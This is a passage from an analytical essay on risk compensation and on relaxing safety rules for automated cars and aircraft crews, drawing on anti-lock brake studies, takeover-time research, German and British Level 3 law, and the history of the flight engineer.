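The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's. In his theory of *risk homeostasis*, each driver has a target level of risk per hour on the road, like the target temperature of a thermostat. Drivers speed up or take less care when driving feels safer than their target, and back off when it feels more dangerous, until the risk returns to its old level. The theory implies that better brakes and straighter roads have no lasting effect on risk, and that only measures that make people less willing to accept risk can succeed. Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the offset to be measured, while Wilde's sets it at 1 for nearly everything an engineer can do.

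Risk on real roads is far from constant. American traffic deaths per mile were more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and more than 800% higher on some rural roads than on urban interstates. Measuring risk per hour instead changes the figures but cannot eliminate the differences. Crossing an intersection is also far more dangerous than driving between intersections, and drivers who know this still do little to even out the risk.

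A defender of Wilde can reply that people hold constant the risk they feel, so a driver on a modern motorway feels about as safe as one on a country road did in 1920. That may be true, but safety measures could then save any number of lives without changing how safe people feel, and the theory would lose the prediction that made it important to regulators. This version keeps Wilde's description of how drivers adjust but drops his claim that they fully offset safety improvements.

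### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and Ohio

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer. On test tracks they shorten most stops, and drivers can feel the improvement. One analysis predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes.

Researchers in Munich tested Wilde's theory by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without the new brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy safety equipment, or reckless people more likely to want fast cars with good brakes. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the team collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

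Taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer accidents of some types and more of others, with no net change in the total, so by a simple count the offset was about 1. But the accidents the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell, though by less than engineers had hoped. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including overconfidence in certain conditions and inattention that came from feeling safer. Such inattention is hard to distinguish from complacency, so even this well-designed trial did not isolate deliberate risk-taking. Taxi drivers also have unusual opportunity and motive to adapt, because they spend all day in the same car and can earn more by driving faster.

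Later American crash data were similarly disappointing. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. To see whether faster driving was the reason, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, used laser guns on highway overpasses in Ohio to measure the speed of cars that had already passed beneath. They filmed nearly 10,000 license plates to look up which cars had the brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes went slightly faster at each site, but the difference was never statistically significant.

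Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting to anti-lock brakes in the real world. But they measured only speed, on four-lane highways where people seldom brake hard, so their evidence supports only a narrower conclusion about speed on such roads. A 1997 study had found that drivers with these brakes followed other cars more closely, a change that speed measurements would not detect.

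The disappointing crash record of anti-lock brakes has a good alternative explanation that doesn't require drivers to have been reckless. In a national survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their own car had the brakes. Others misread the way the pedal felt when the brakes engaged, and some took their foot off it. On loose gravel, the brakes lengthened stops by about 27%. A later analysis, in 2000, found that the brakes appeared to help in most types of crash, so part of the early shortfall may have been temporary.

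Dividing expected crashes by actual crashes cannot settle such disputes, and Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most road safety research cannot settle them either. Test tracks remove the danger that drivers would respond to. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they omit everyone who avoided a crash by driving carefully. Maheshri and Winston put more trust in comparisons between whole states or regions, such as Cohen and Einav's. In 2006, Winston, Maheshri and a colleague reported that riskier driving appeared to cancel out the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

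### Speeding with the automation on

Partial automation changes how driving feels far more than anti-lock brakes do, so a sizable response would be no surprise. Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, recorded 24 people for a month each over about 38,000 miles. Twelve drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and 12 drove a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, a system that works only on highways with controlled access. (The Autopian's *Having Driver Assistance Tech In Your Car Probably Causes You To Speed*, an account of the study from April 2026, mistakenly had everyone driving both cars.)

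The researchers counted an episode of speeding whenever a car stayed above the limit for at least three seconds. On highways, these episodes lasted 2.9 times as long with the automation on as in manual driving, and drivers exceeded the limit by 1.3 times as much. The first figure probably exaggerates the change, because a manual driver whose speed varies around the limit produces several short episodes, while automation holding a set speed produces a single long one. Drivers may also switch the automation on when the road is clear enough to speed.

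An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2021), partly avoids both problems. The probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% when the car also kept to the center of its lane. Speeding drivers exceeded the limit by 6.1 mph in manual driving and by about 7 mph with either system. The comparison covered free-flowing traffic, according to the title of the 2022 journal version, so congestion is unlikely to explain the gap. Nearly all of the increase came with adaptive cruise control alone, which does not steer the car.

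Drivers using cruise control choose their own speed, so speeding seems more deliberate than a wandering glance and is better evidence of risk compensation. It still does not show that people speed *because* they feel safer. In the 2025 study, the Tesla drivers exceeded the limit on residential streets by an average of 5.4 mph, compared with 3.4 mph for the Cadillac drivers, and the gap widened over the month. Super Cruise does not work on those streets, and the researchers attributed the difference to the Tesla being electric. An electric motor does not protect anyone in a crash, but people may drive a quick, quiet car faster because it is easy. The same could be true of a car that holds its own speed. Gershon and colleagues say that the automation may or may not be the cause.

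Interviews can reveal drivers' motives, which speed records don't show. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, analyzed hour-long telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers whose cars had features such as adaptive cruise control, collision warnings and reversing cameras. Some said they followed other cars more closely with cruise control on, to keep it from disengaging. One participant said her husband drove at 120 km/h where the limit was 100 because he expected the car to warn him and brake. Her account closely fits the definition of risk compensation, but it is secondhand.

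Other answers fit the theory less well. The same woman said she normally drove 10 km/h below the limit but set the cruise control at the limit, so she drove faster with it on but did not speed. Another participant switched the system on when too tired to drive safely, because it would probably react sooner than they would. The system helped if this person would have driven anyway, but it made a dangerous trip possible if they would otherwise have stayed at home. A third kept farther back from the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning.

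These interviews record what people say about themselves and their spouses, and some participants had hardly used the features in their cars. The interviews show that some drivers reason as Peltzman supposed, but not how many do or how much their driving changes. The speeding studies and the Ohio observations measured behavior directly, and the Munich trial measured both behavior and accidents. Direct measurements have also given mixed results. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios review earlier studies of adaptive cruise control. Two found that users paid less attention to the road and reacted more slowly, while another found no significant change in speed or following distance.

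People outside the automated car may also offset some of the safety it adds. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), 36 people drove in a simulator among automated cars that behaved defensively. As those cars became more common, aggressive drivers more often turned left without yielding, and both aggressive and moderate drivers changed lanes in riskier ways. Defensive drivers did not change their behavior. Drivers in a simulator face no physical danger, so the size of the effect may differ on real roads. If the effect is real, imposing duties on the person inside the automated car would not prevent it.

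None of this shows that drivers use up the whole benefit. Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2025 research with a colleague as credible evidence that even low levels of autonomous safety technology can reduce accidents and deaths. That implies an offset below 1 for the technology as people actually use it, which includes speeding.

### Whether a legal duty changes conduct

Relaxing a rule can change behavior only if people were following it. Bans on hand-held phones are a useful test of compliance because they forbid what drivers of partly automated cars most want to do.

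Iowa introduced such a ban in 2025. A year later Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which tracks driving through phones, and the insurer Nationwide published an analysis of more than 140 million trips. Drivers handled their phones 6.9% less and made 6.2% fewer hand-held calls, according to Carscoops' *Insurers Say Iowa's Phone Ban Prevented 470 Crashes, Give Or Take 20%*. Nationwide customers who had agreed to monitoring tapped their screens 13.6% less once full enforcement began.

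The companies estimated the 470 prevented crashes with a model that combined the change in phone use with historical crash data. They did not adjust for weather, traffic volume or fuel prices, so the stated 20% margin of error is too narrow. They also could not say how many drivers made the 140 million trips. The trips cover about the law's first year, which is a weak basis for comparison with driving before it. The fall in phone use is more believable than the fall in crashes, but the ban may not have caused all of it, since there was no comparison group from a state without a new law.

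Seat-belt laws have a stronger record. Some let police stop a car solely because someone in it is unbelted, while weaker ones require another reason for the stop. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Anderson and colleagues, in a 2023 reexamination, linked the stricter laws to 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. Cohen and Einav had also found that the type of enforcement strongly affects how much a law raises belt use. This is discouraging for rules that require people to watch an automated system, because police can see a missing belt or a raised phone but can't see whether a driver is paying attention.

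If the Iowa estimate is about right, and repealing the ban simply reversed its effect, phone use would rise by about 7%. In the earlier invented example of texting in a Tesla, dropping the warnings reduced total risk unless texting tripled, so a 7% rise would leave nearly all of that benefit intact. But the Iowa figure describes ordinary drivers, most of whom had to steer whether or not the law let them hold a phone. A driver whose car steers itself has much more freedom to act on a new permission. Dropping the warnings also removes a check that operated on every trip, while a driver in Iowa might go years without meeting a police officer who enforced the ban. Lifting a duty also need not reverse the effect of imposing it, because some people will keep a habit they formed under the law and others will take repeal as a sign that the danger was never serious.

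Several American states repealed laws that required motorcyclists to wear helmets, and Science Serving Society reports that deaths rose by about as much as the fall in helmet use would predict. So the laws had been changing behavior, and riders without helmets did not ride carefully enough to make up for the lost protection. No new machine replaced the helmet, so the repeals provide little evidence about whether a better car could compensate for a less attentive driver. They do provide evidence against the hope that people who give up a protection will become more careful by themselves. Drivers do slow down on slippery roads, where they can feel the danger, and serious injuries become less common there, but a driver who is reading a message while the car steers has no comparable feeling to act on.

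## Permission to look away while staying ready to drive

Reading messages at the wheel of a partly automated car is usually illegal, even if the carmaker has softened its warnings, as Tesla did. In a conditionally automated (Level 3) car, looking away can be legal if the driver stays ready to take over. Premise 3 of the erosion argument is that people who have disengaged take over badly. How much that matters depends on how much notice the car gives and what it does if nobody responds.

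### The German law of 2017

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to settle whether a driver who looked away while the car drove itself would be acting negligently. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the federal government's evaluation of the change, sets out the rule. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while an approved system is driving, but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. The driver must resume control without delay in two situations:

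- The system requests it.
- The driver recognizes, or ought to recognize from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold.

"Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which depends on the facts of each case. The car must also be able to follow traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, and recognize when a human needs to drive. It must then alert the driver with enough time to spare, using a signal that the driver can see, hear or otherwise perceive. The statute does not specify how much time is enough. Ordinary driver assistance does not meet these requirements, so a driver who turns away while using it can still be negligent.

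A driver can respond to a request without watching for it, much as people answer a telephone. Requiring drivers to respond to obvious circumstances is harder to reconcile with letting them look away, because people mostly notice such circumstances by looking. When the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, considered the amendment, it heard examples of obvious circumstances that included important road signs and bad weather. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought that someone who was not concentrating would be unlikely to notice a road sign or that the car was disobeying it.

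The phrase could be read narrowly, to cover only things a driver would notice while looking elsewhere, such as hail on the roof or smoke in the cabin. That duty would be fair, but drivers who met it would catch few of the machine's errors. A broader reading would restore part of the duty to watch, but drivers wouldn't know which part. A court would have to choose between the readings after a crash, when knowing what went wrong makes it seem more obvious than it was to a driver watching a film.

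Other countries have instead tried listing the events that users must respond to. French law requires the user of a Level 3 car to take over immediately to obey a traffic officer or let an emergency vehicle pass. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users stay alert for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures. A siren suits such a list better than a road sign because people can hear it without looking, but a user who is deaf or playing loud music may miss it. The two British commissions suspected that such lists reflect the machine's limits rather than what a disengaged person can do.

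### Britain's user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the person in the driving seat a new legal status, "user-in-charge", while an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

This immunity ends when the transition period following a transition demand (the British term for a takeover request) runs out, whether or not the person has taken the wheel. It can continue, however, if the car then breaches certain authorization requirements. Under the Act, people who have just taken over are also not liable for the result of a problem the car created, provided they have since driven as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

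In other respects the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user has left, and it does not protect anyone who tampers with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorized. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated car in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when switching the feature on. German law also depends on what is obvious, but the British offence applies when the user has every reason to be looking.

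Anyone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, usually, that no transition period had expired. A driver could hardly prove this from memory, so the claim depends heavily on what the car records.

### Failing to avert a risk

A user-in-charge may look up and see that the car is about to hurt someone. In 2018 the commissions asked the public whether it should be a crime for a user who knows of a risk of serious injury not to take reasonable steps to avert it. Their example was a car that edges forward without detecting an injured person lying on the ground, while the user ignores bystanders' shouts.

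The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published an analysis of the replies in 2019. Of the 126 people and organizations that answered, 49 (39%) supported an offence, 27 (21%) opposed it, and 50 gave some other answer. Supporters, including several groups that represent cyclists and pedestrians, thought it would deter irresponsible behavior. Some respondents wanted users to monitor the car at all times, which would have removed the permission to look away.

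Opponents argued that people who grab the wheel at short notice often make matters worse, and that a threat of prosecution would encourage them to try. The insurer Direct Line Group said users might be liable for damage if they intervened wrongly and criminally liable if they failed to intervene. Others feared that manufacturers would rely on people to intervene and build less capable cars. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, thought the worst cases might already amount to the Scottish crime of culpable and reckless conduct.

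The law firm Burges Salmon made the strongest objection, which was that if the offence applies only to users who know of a risk, users can best avoid liability by paying as little attention as possible. Lawmakers could close that loophole by also punishing users who *ought* to have known, but users could then comply only by watching the road. The German law has this second problem. The criminal liability part of the British Act creates no offence of failing to avert a risk, so a few people may watch a preventable injury happen without breaking that law.

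### What the car must do

UN Regulation 157 governs the car, leaving rules for the person in the driver's seat to national law. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and at first covered only systems that kept a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The UN later extended it to speeds of up to 130 km/h and to lane changes, as Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) describe in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a Virginia Tech review.

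Under the regulation, the car must give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. Built-in entertainment screens must switch off as soon as the takeover request begins, which removes a distraction and also alerts the driver. The car must also ignore light pressure on the steering wheel, so that the driver doesn't take over by accident.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the takeover signal to include vibration as well as sound and light, because one in six people in Britain has some hearing loss. They declined to say how long a takeover should last because they found no reliable evidence for a single figure, and they left each manufacturer to justify its own.

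### How a takeover works

A person who has been watching a film must do several things before driving safely:

1. Look: turn from the screen to the road.
2. Grip: put hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals.
3. Understand: work out where the other vehicles are, what they are about to do, and why the car has asked for help.
4. Act: steer or brake deliberately, then bring the car under steady control.

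These steps overlap, and researchers disagree about when to stop timing. In their systematic review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) distinguish two common endpoints. Some studies measure the time until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel.

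Drivers put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation because gripping a wheel is nearly a reflex. The movement is the same every time, and a driver can begin it without knowing anything about the traffic. Understanding the situation takes longer when it is more complex. Two of the studies that Liang and colleagues cite found that the time people need to become physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another.

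A sensor in the steering wheel therefore can't establish that the driver understands the traffic around them. If the car gives up control as soon as the sensor detects a grip, it may hand over to someone who does not yet know what is in the next lane. Even the driver's first conscious use of the controls is imperfect evidence, since a frightened driver may brake hard before seeing why the alarm went off. The commissions suggested that regulators might require cars to check the driver's gaze and head movement as well.

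### How long people need

The largest summary of takeover times is Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, as Liang and colleagues report. These averages differ partly because researchers measured different things and gave drivers different tasks.

Traffic can affect response time more than the driver's previous activity does. In a 2016 experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. In a 2019 experiment, people watching a video responded about as fast as people talking on the phone. Studies disagree about age. One found that older drivers were slower when interrupted while reading, while another found no significant difference.

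People also respond faster when they have less time. In a 2013 study, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds before reaching the problem, and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Rushed drivers tend to overreact and drive worse, so a short takeover time is poor evidence that someone was ready. The study also found that even drivers given 7 seconds had little awareness of what was happening around them.

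The slowest drivers are a bigger concern than the average ones. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which takeovers with no urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The driver who took 25.7 seconds might have been faster in an emergency. But takeover times generally have a long tail, so a system designed around the average will give the slowest drivers too little time.

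For this reason, researchers usually recommend giving drivers much more time than they need on average. Using ten studies, Liang and colleagues calculated that the typical recommendation was 2.65 seconds to take over plus 6 seconds to spare. The UN's minimum of 10 seconds is slightly above that total. But individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and in one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds rather than 15. Hua and colleagues conclude that 10 seconds is often enough after an undemanding activity but may not be after an absorbing one or on a complicated road.

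If every driver gets a very long warning, those who see nothing wrong may treat the early request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favor a flexible warning period, which the car sets by predicting how long the particular driver will need on that road and adding a margin. To do that well, the car would have to monitor the driver closely, so the driver's freedom to look away would depend on that monitoring.

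### Ten seconds of road

The distance a car covers during a takeover is its speed multiplied by the time. At a constant speed, the average takeover, the UN minimum and the slowest study average give these distances:

| Speed | 2.72 seconds | 10 seconds | 19.79 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 330 m |
| 95 km/h | 72 m | 264 m | 522 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 715 m |

These distances show how far ahead the system must identify situations it can't handle. The car doesn't cover them with nobody in control, because it should still be driving itself for the first 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car that gives 10 seconds' notice without slowing down has to identify a problem 361 metres away. It can do that from a map if the problem is the end of the motorway. If the problem is a mattress lying beyond a bend, the car's sensors may detect it much too late for the driver to take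 over.

A driver who is ready to take over therefore helps mainly with problems that develop slowly. The car has to handle sudden ones alone, and raising the permitted speed from 60 to 130 km/h more than doubles the distance within which a problem is too sudden for the driver to handle.

### Evidence from real roads

Most of the experiments took place in simulators, where participants face no danger and probably expect something to happen. An analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, found an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. But the people in those cars may well have been test drivers whose job was to watch the road. If so, their times are weak evidence of how quickly customers watching films would take over.

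Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 occasions on which drivers of Level 2 cars took over, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was simply keeping to a lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after that moment.

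This shows that risk can keep rising after a human has taken control, so a study that stops measuring when the driver first brakes misses part of the takeover. It does not show that taking over created the danger, since drivers often step in because a gap is closing, and brakes take a moment to work. These drivers were also required to keep watching and mostly chose when to intervene, while a driver whom the car interrupts during a film has neither advantage.

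The evidence supports a moderate version of premise 3. Awake people usually respond within 10 seconds, but they often take back control before they understand the situation, and a minority are much slower. With a long warning on a simple road, most awake people should be able to take over.

### Sleep and permitted distractions

All of this assumes the driver is awake. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue, which long periods of boredom can cause, from drowsiness, a strong urge to sleep that dulls the senses and slows movement. Prolonged fatigue can turn into drowsiness. Hua and colleagues found studies of Level 3 driving that recorded people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence. A sleeping driver may miss the request altogether, in which case a few more seconds would not help.

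Banning films and email could leave drivers bored and less alert. In their 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission raised the possibility that a permitted activity might keep drivers alert, especially on a built-in screen that switches off when the driver needs to take over. The commissions reported that, of the 121 respondents who answered, 63 (52%) opposed letting users of Level 3 cars do other things and 19 (16%) supported it. One law firm pointed out that employers in other monotonous and dangerous jobs use breaks and rotation to keep people alert, rather than distractions. The RAC Foundation, a motoring charity, thought it "complete madness" to authorize such cars at all.

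Supporters replied that drivers would read, put on make-up and send email whatever the law said. One consultancy called it absurd to demand attention from people who cannot leave their phones alone even while driving. If supporters are right, a ban would mostly create more lawbreakers. A permitted screen that switches itself off would also be safer than a forbidden phone that stays on.

In 2022 the commissions recommended a compromise that would let a user-in-charge look at a built-in screen that cuts out on a transition demand, while keeping the bans on hand-held phones and other screens. They also recommended making it an offence to sleep. That would deter planned naps but not people who fall asleep unintentionally, and a car can protect them only by detecting that they are asleep and waking them. A draft UN resolution proposed that automated systems should monitor whether the driver is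 ready and able to respond.

### When nobody responds

The best argument for these laws is that they do not rely on the driver alone. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission described two safeguards. At the end of the transition period, the user becomes legally responsible for the driving, which gives them a reason to respond. If they still do nothing, the car must reduce the danger itself, at least by coming to a controlled stop in its lane with hazard lights flashing.

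In a later consultation, a substantial minority of respondents wanted a stricter requirement, under which a car would count as self-driving only if it could stop safely *outside* a lane of moving traffic. The commissions rejected this as a fixed rule. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so the rule would have required more of a machine than of a human driver, and might have delayed self-driving cars too long.

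Stopping in a live lane is tolerable if it seldom happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car asks for help every 200 km and its drivers fail to answer one request in 100. The car will then stop itself once every 20,000 km. If it drives itself for 10,000 km a year, its owner might see this happen about every two years, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars will make 50,000 unplanned stops on motorways each year. In the earlier formula, *f* × *m* now gives the rate of stops rather than the rate of crashes. The harm also depends on how often a stop leads to a collision. Engineers and road operators can make collisions less likely without making drivers more attentive, for example with a system that detects a stationary car and closes the lane behind it.

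The commissions wanted manufacturers to disclose, in each car's safety case, how likely users are to miss a request. Regulators have rarely had an estimate of *m* before approving a relaxation, and this disclosure would give them one.

### Who pays

A second defence of these laws is that they make the company responsible for the driving. It is unfair to blame people for failing to see something when the law allowed them to look away. Under the commissions' scheme for Britain, if the car drives in a way that would be criminal for a human, the matter is between the regulator and the company that put the car forward for authorization. An insurer compensates victims directly, without anyone having to prove fault.

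Under German law, the transfer of responsibility is less clear-cut. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the car's registered keeper remains liable for damage whether or not anyone was at fault. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless they prove they took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without waiting for engineers to settle disputes about the software. For automated vehicles, Germany doubled the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million.

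The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but these claims often fail because the insurer has to prove a specific breach of duty in a very complex system, often with limited access to the data. When a claim fails, insurers bear the cost and pass it on to car owners through premiums. The manufacturer then has a weaker financial incentive to improve safety than the theory predicts.

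A new EU directive on product liability should help. It counts software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that costs are expected to move gradually from keepers and insurers to manufacturers, so in Germany the shift is still largely a forecast.

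### Few cars and little evidence

The 2017 law required the German government to evaluate the new rules. When the government reported in April 2021, no Level 3 car had gained approval in Germany and it knew of no applications, so it had nothing to evaluate. There had been no international standard for such cars until Regulation 157 came into force three months earlier. Manufacturers could have sought an exemption under EU rules, but none had done so.

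Cars that let drivers look away came to market slowly. Honda began selling a Level 3 system in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz did so in Germany in 2022, followed by BMW in 2024. Mercedes also offered its system in California and Nevada, for heavy highway traffic at up to 40 mph. In Germany, each system cost roughly €6,000 extra. BMW's worked at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes' eventually worked at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane of a motorway and behind another vehicle.

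In early 2026 BMW and Mercedes announced that they were dropping Level 3 from these models. The reasons were high costs and low demand, according to press reports cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. BMW's system needed more elaborate sensors and computers, and drivers could use it only in a limited range of conditions. Both companies returned to Level 2 systems, though Mercedes described its decision as a pause.

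The stated reasons were commercial, so the withdrawal is not evidence that drivers failed to take over. It is more of a problem for one argument in favor of the laws. The British commissions wanted manufacturers to gain a clear commercial advantage from building a car that is safe without human monitoring, but in Germany too few customers were evidently willing to pay €6,000 for the right to look away in slow motorway traffic. A Level 2 car is cheaper to build and works on more roads, and some of its drivers look away anyway.

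The episode also produced little public evidence about safety. Hua and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that little was known about how Level 3 systems perform on real roads or their role in collisions. German registration figures do not show which cars have the system, and the manufacturers have not published sales figures for it. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far people have driven with the system on.

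Even a perfect record would prove little with so few cars. Suppose 1,000 of them each drove 1,000 km under automation without a crash. By a standard statistical rule, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the total distance driven, at 95% confidence. That is 3 crashes per million kilometres, or 3,000 per billion, which is 30 times the rate of 100 per billion for ordinary driving in the first section's invented example.

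Takeover times would be easier to study than crashes because takeovers happen much more often. Every car approved under Regulation 157 must record when the system switches on and off and when it issues a transition demand. Researchers could use those records to measure how quickly ordinary owners respond after months of use, which they cannot do in a simulator. The records are less useful for studying collisions. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission warned that early systems might fail to register an impact with a pedestrian or cyclist. The regulation also does not require the car to record its location, although German law does.

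### Cars without controls

Some companies are trying to build vehicles that don't need a person ready to drive. While Mercedes was taking Level 3 out of its private cars, it was preparing a driverless S-Class taxi for 2026, and Volkswagen had similar plans for a van. Popa reported that American regulators may scrap the rule requiring a steering wheel, which would make such vehicles easier to build.

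A car without a steering wheel removes the contradictions in the German law, since nobody on board has to notice anything or wake up in time. It also removes whatever protection a ready driver gave. In the break-even formula, *m* rises to 1 for the people in the car, so how much better the machine must be depends on how often ready drivers helped when it needed them. To find that out, regulators need the takeover records from Level 3 cars, whose makers have just stopped offering the system in new models.

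## Removing the second watcher: aircraft crews and vehicle supervisors

Airlines have been taking people away from the controls for about seventy years, while the car industry has only begun to. A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Only the pilots remain, and some manufacturers want to let one of them sleep during the cruise. Relaxing the rules in this way leaves someone on watch but removes the colleague who might have caught that person's mistakes.

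### What a second watcher adds

Suppose one person misses 10% of a machine's errors, and a second person checking the same machine also misses 10%. The chance that an error gets past both of them is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If the two people miss errors independently, the second misses 10% of the errors the first missed, and the pair misses 1% of all errors. But an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other. If the second person misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses 10% × 50%, or 5%. This can happen even if the second person still misses only 10% of errors overall.

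These figures also determine how much better the machine must become before removing one watcher is safe. By the break-even formula, replacing a pair that misses 1% with one person who misses 10% requires a machine that fails 90% less often. If the pair misses 5% because the second watcher tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the machine needs to fail only 50% less often.

People monitoring the same system miss the same problems when they share training, instruments and fatigue, or when each relies on the other to look. In 1972, two pilots and a flight engineer on an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, and none of them noticed in time that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. The jet crashed in the Everglades. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator in 2001 and found that pairs were no better than pilots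 flying alone at catching errors that the automation had led them into.

A second pilot may add little protection against a faulty display, which can mislead both pilots, but a great deal against sudden illness, because two pilots seldom have a heart attack on the same flight. Some airlines also have their pilots eat different meals so that the same food doesn't make both of them ill.

### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

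The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at a panel of gauges and switches, managing fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. By the 1960s manufacturers could simplify these systems enough for two pilots to run them in smaller jets. The first Boeing 737s still had a crew of three, partly because of the policy of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main American pilots' union, according to its paper *Aviation's Safeguard*. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly 737s with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

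The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a McDonnell Douglas jet that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified for two pilots in August 1980. An agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later, President Reagan appointed a three-member panel, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), to review the FAA's decision and advise on two-person crews for the coming Boeing 757 and 767. In July, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the panel reported that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely without a third. It also accepted two-pilot crews for the new Boeings.

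The panel could draw on years of experience with both crew sizes. Airlines had flown earlier DC-9s with two pilots since the mid-1960s, alongside Boeing 727s with three crew members, and the accident records showed no sign that the third person made flights safer. The engineer's work was also disappearing, because the new aircraft would manage most of their own systems and alert the pilots to faults.

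The case for keeping a third person did not depend only on the panel of switches. IFALPA's *Flight Crew Complement*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, argues that a third crew member helps with awareness of the whole situation, catching errors, looking out for other aircraft, communications and emergencies. Other measures took over much of this work:

- Automatic systems balanced the fuel and regulated cabin pressure, and screens displayed faults with the steps for dealing with them.
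- Collision-avoidance equipment, which the United States required on large airliners by the end of 1993, supplemented the lookout.
- Airlines began to train captains to listen to their crews and junior pilots to speak up, which made the remaining cross-check more useful.

The last of these may have mattered as much as the electronics, because a third watcher adds little if the captain can dismiss the warning. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM flight engineer asked whether another jumbo jet was still on the runway. The captain dismissed the question and continued the take-off, and the collision killed 583 people.

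The later record is good. The National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers 1978 to 1990, calls American airline operations "extremely safe" and notes that the accident rate had declined. Two-pilot jets have since become standard, and ALPA calls the present period the safest in the history of passenger flying. Engines, navigation and ground-collision warnings improved over the same decades, so a third person might still have prevented some accidents, but any harm from removing the engineer was too small to show against those improvements.

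Removing the flight engineer is the best example of a relaxed rule that held up. Manufacturers had automated the engineer's main work before the rule changed, and years of flying had tested two-pilot crews. The two remaining pilots could also still check each other and take over from each other, a safeguard that a lone pilot would not have.

### One pilot in a jet built for two

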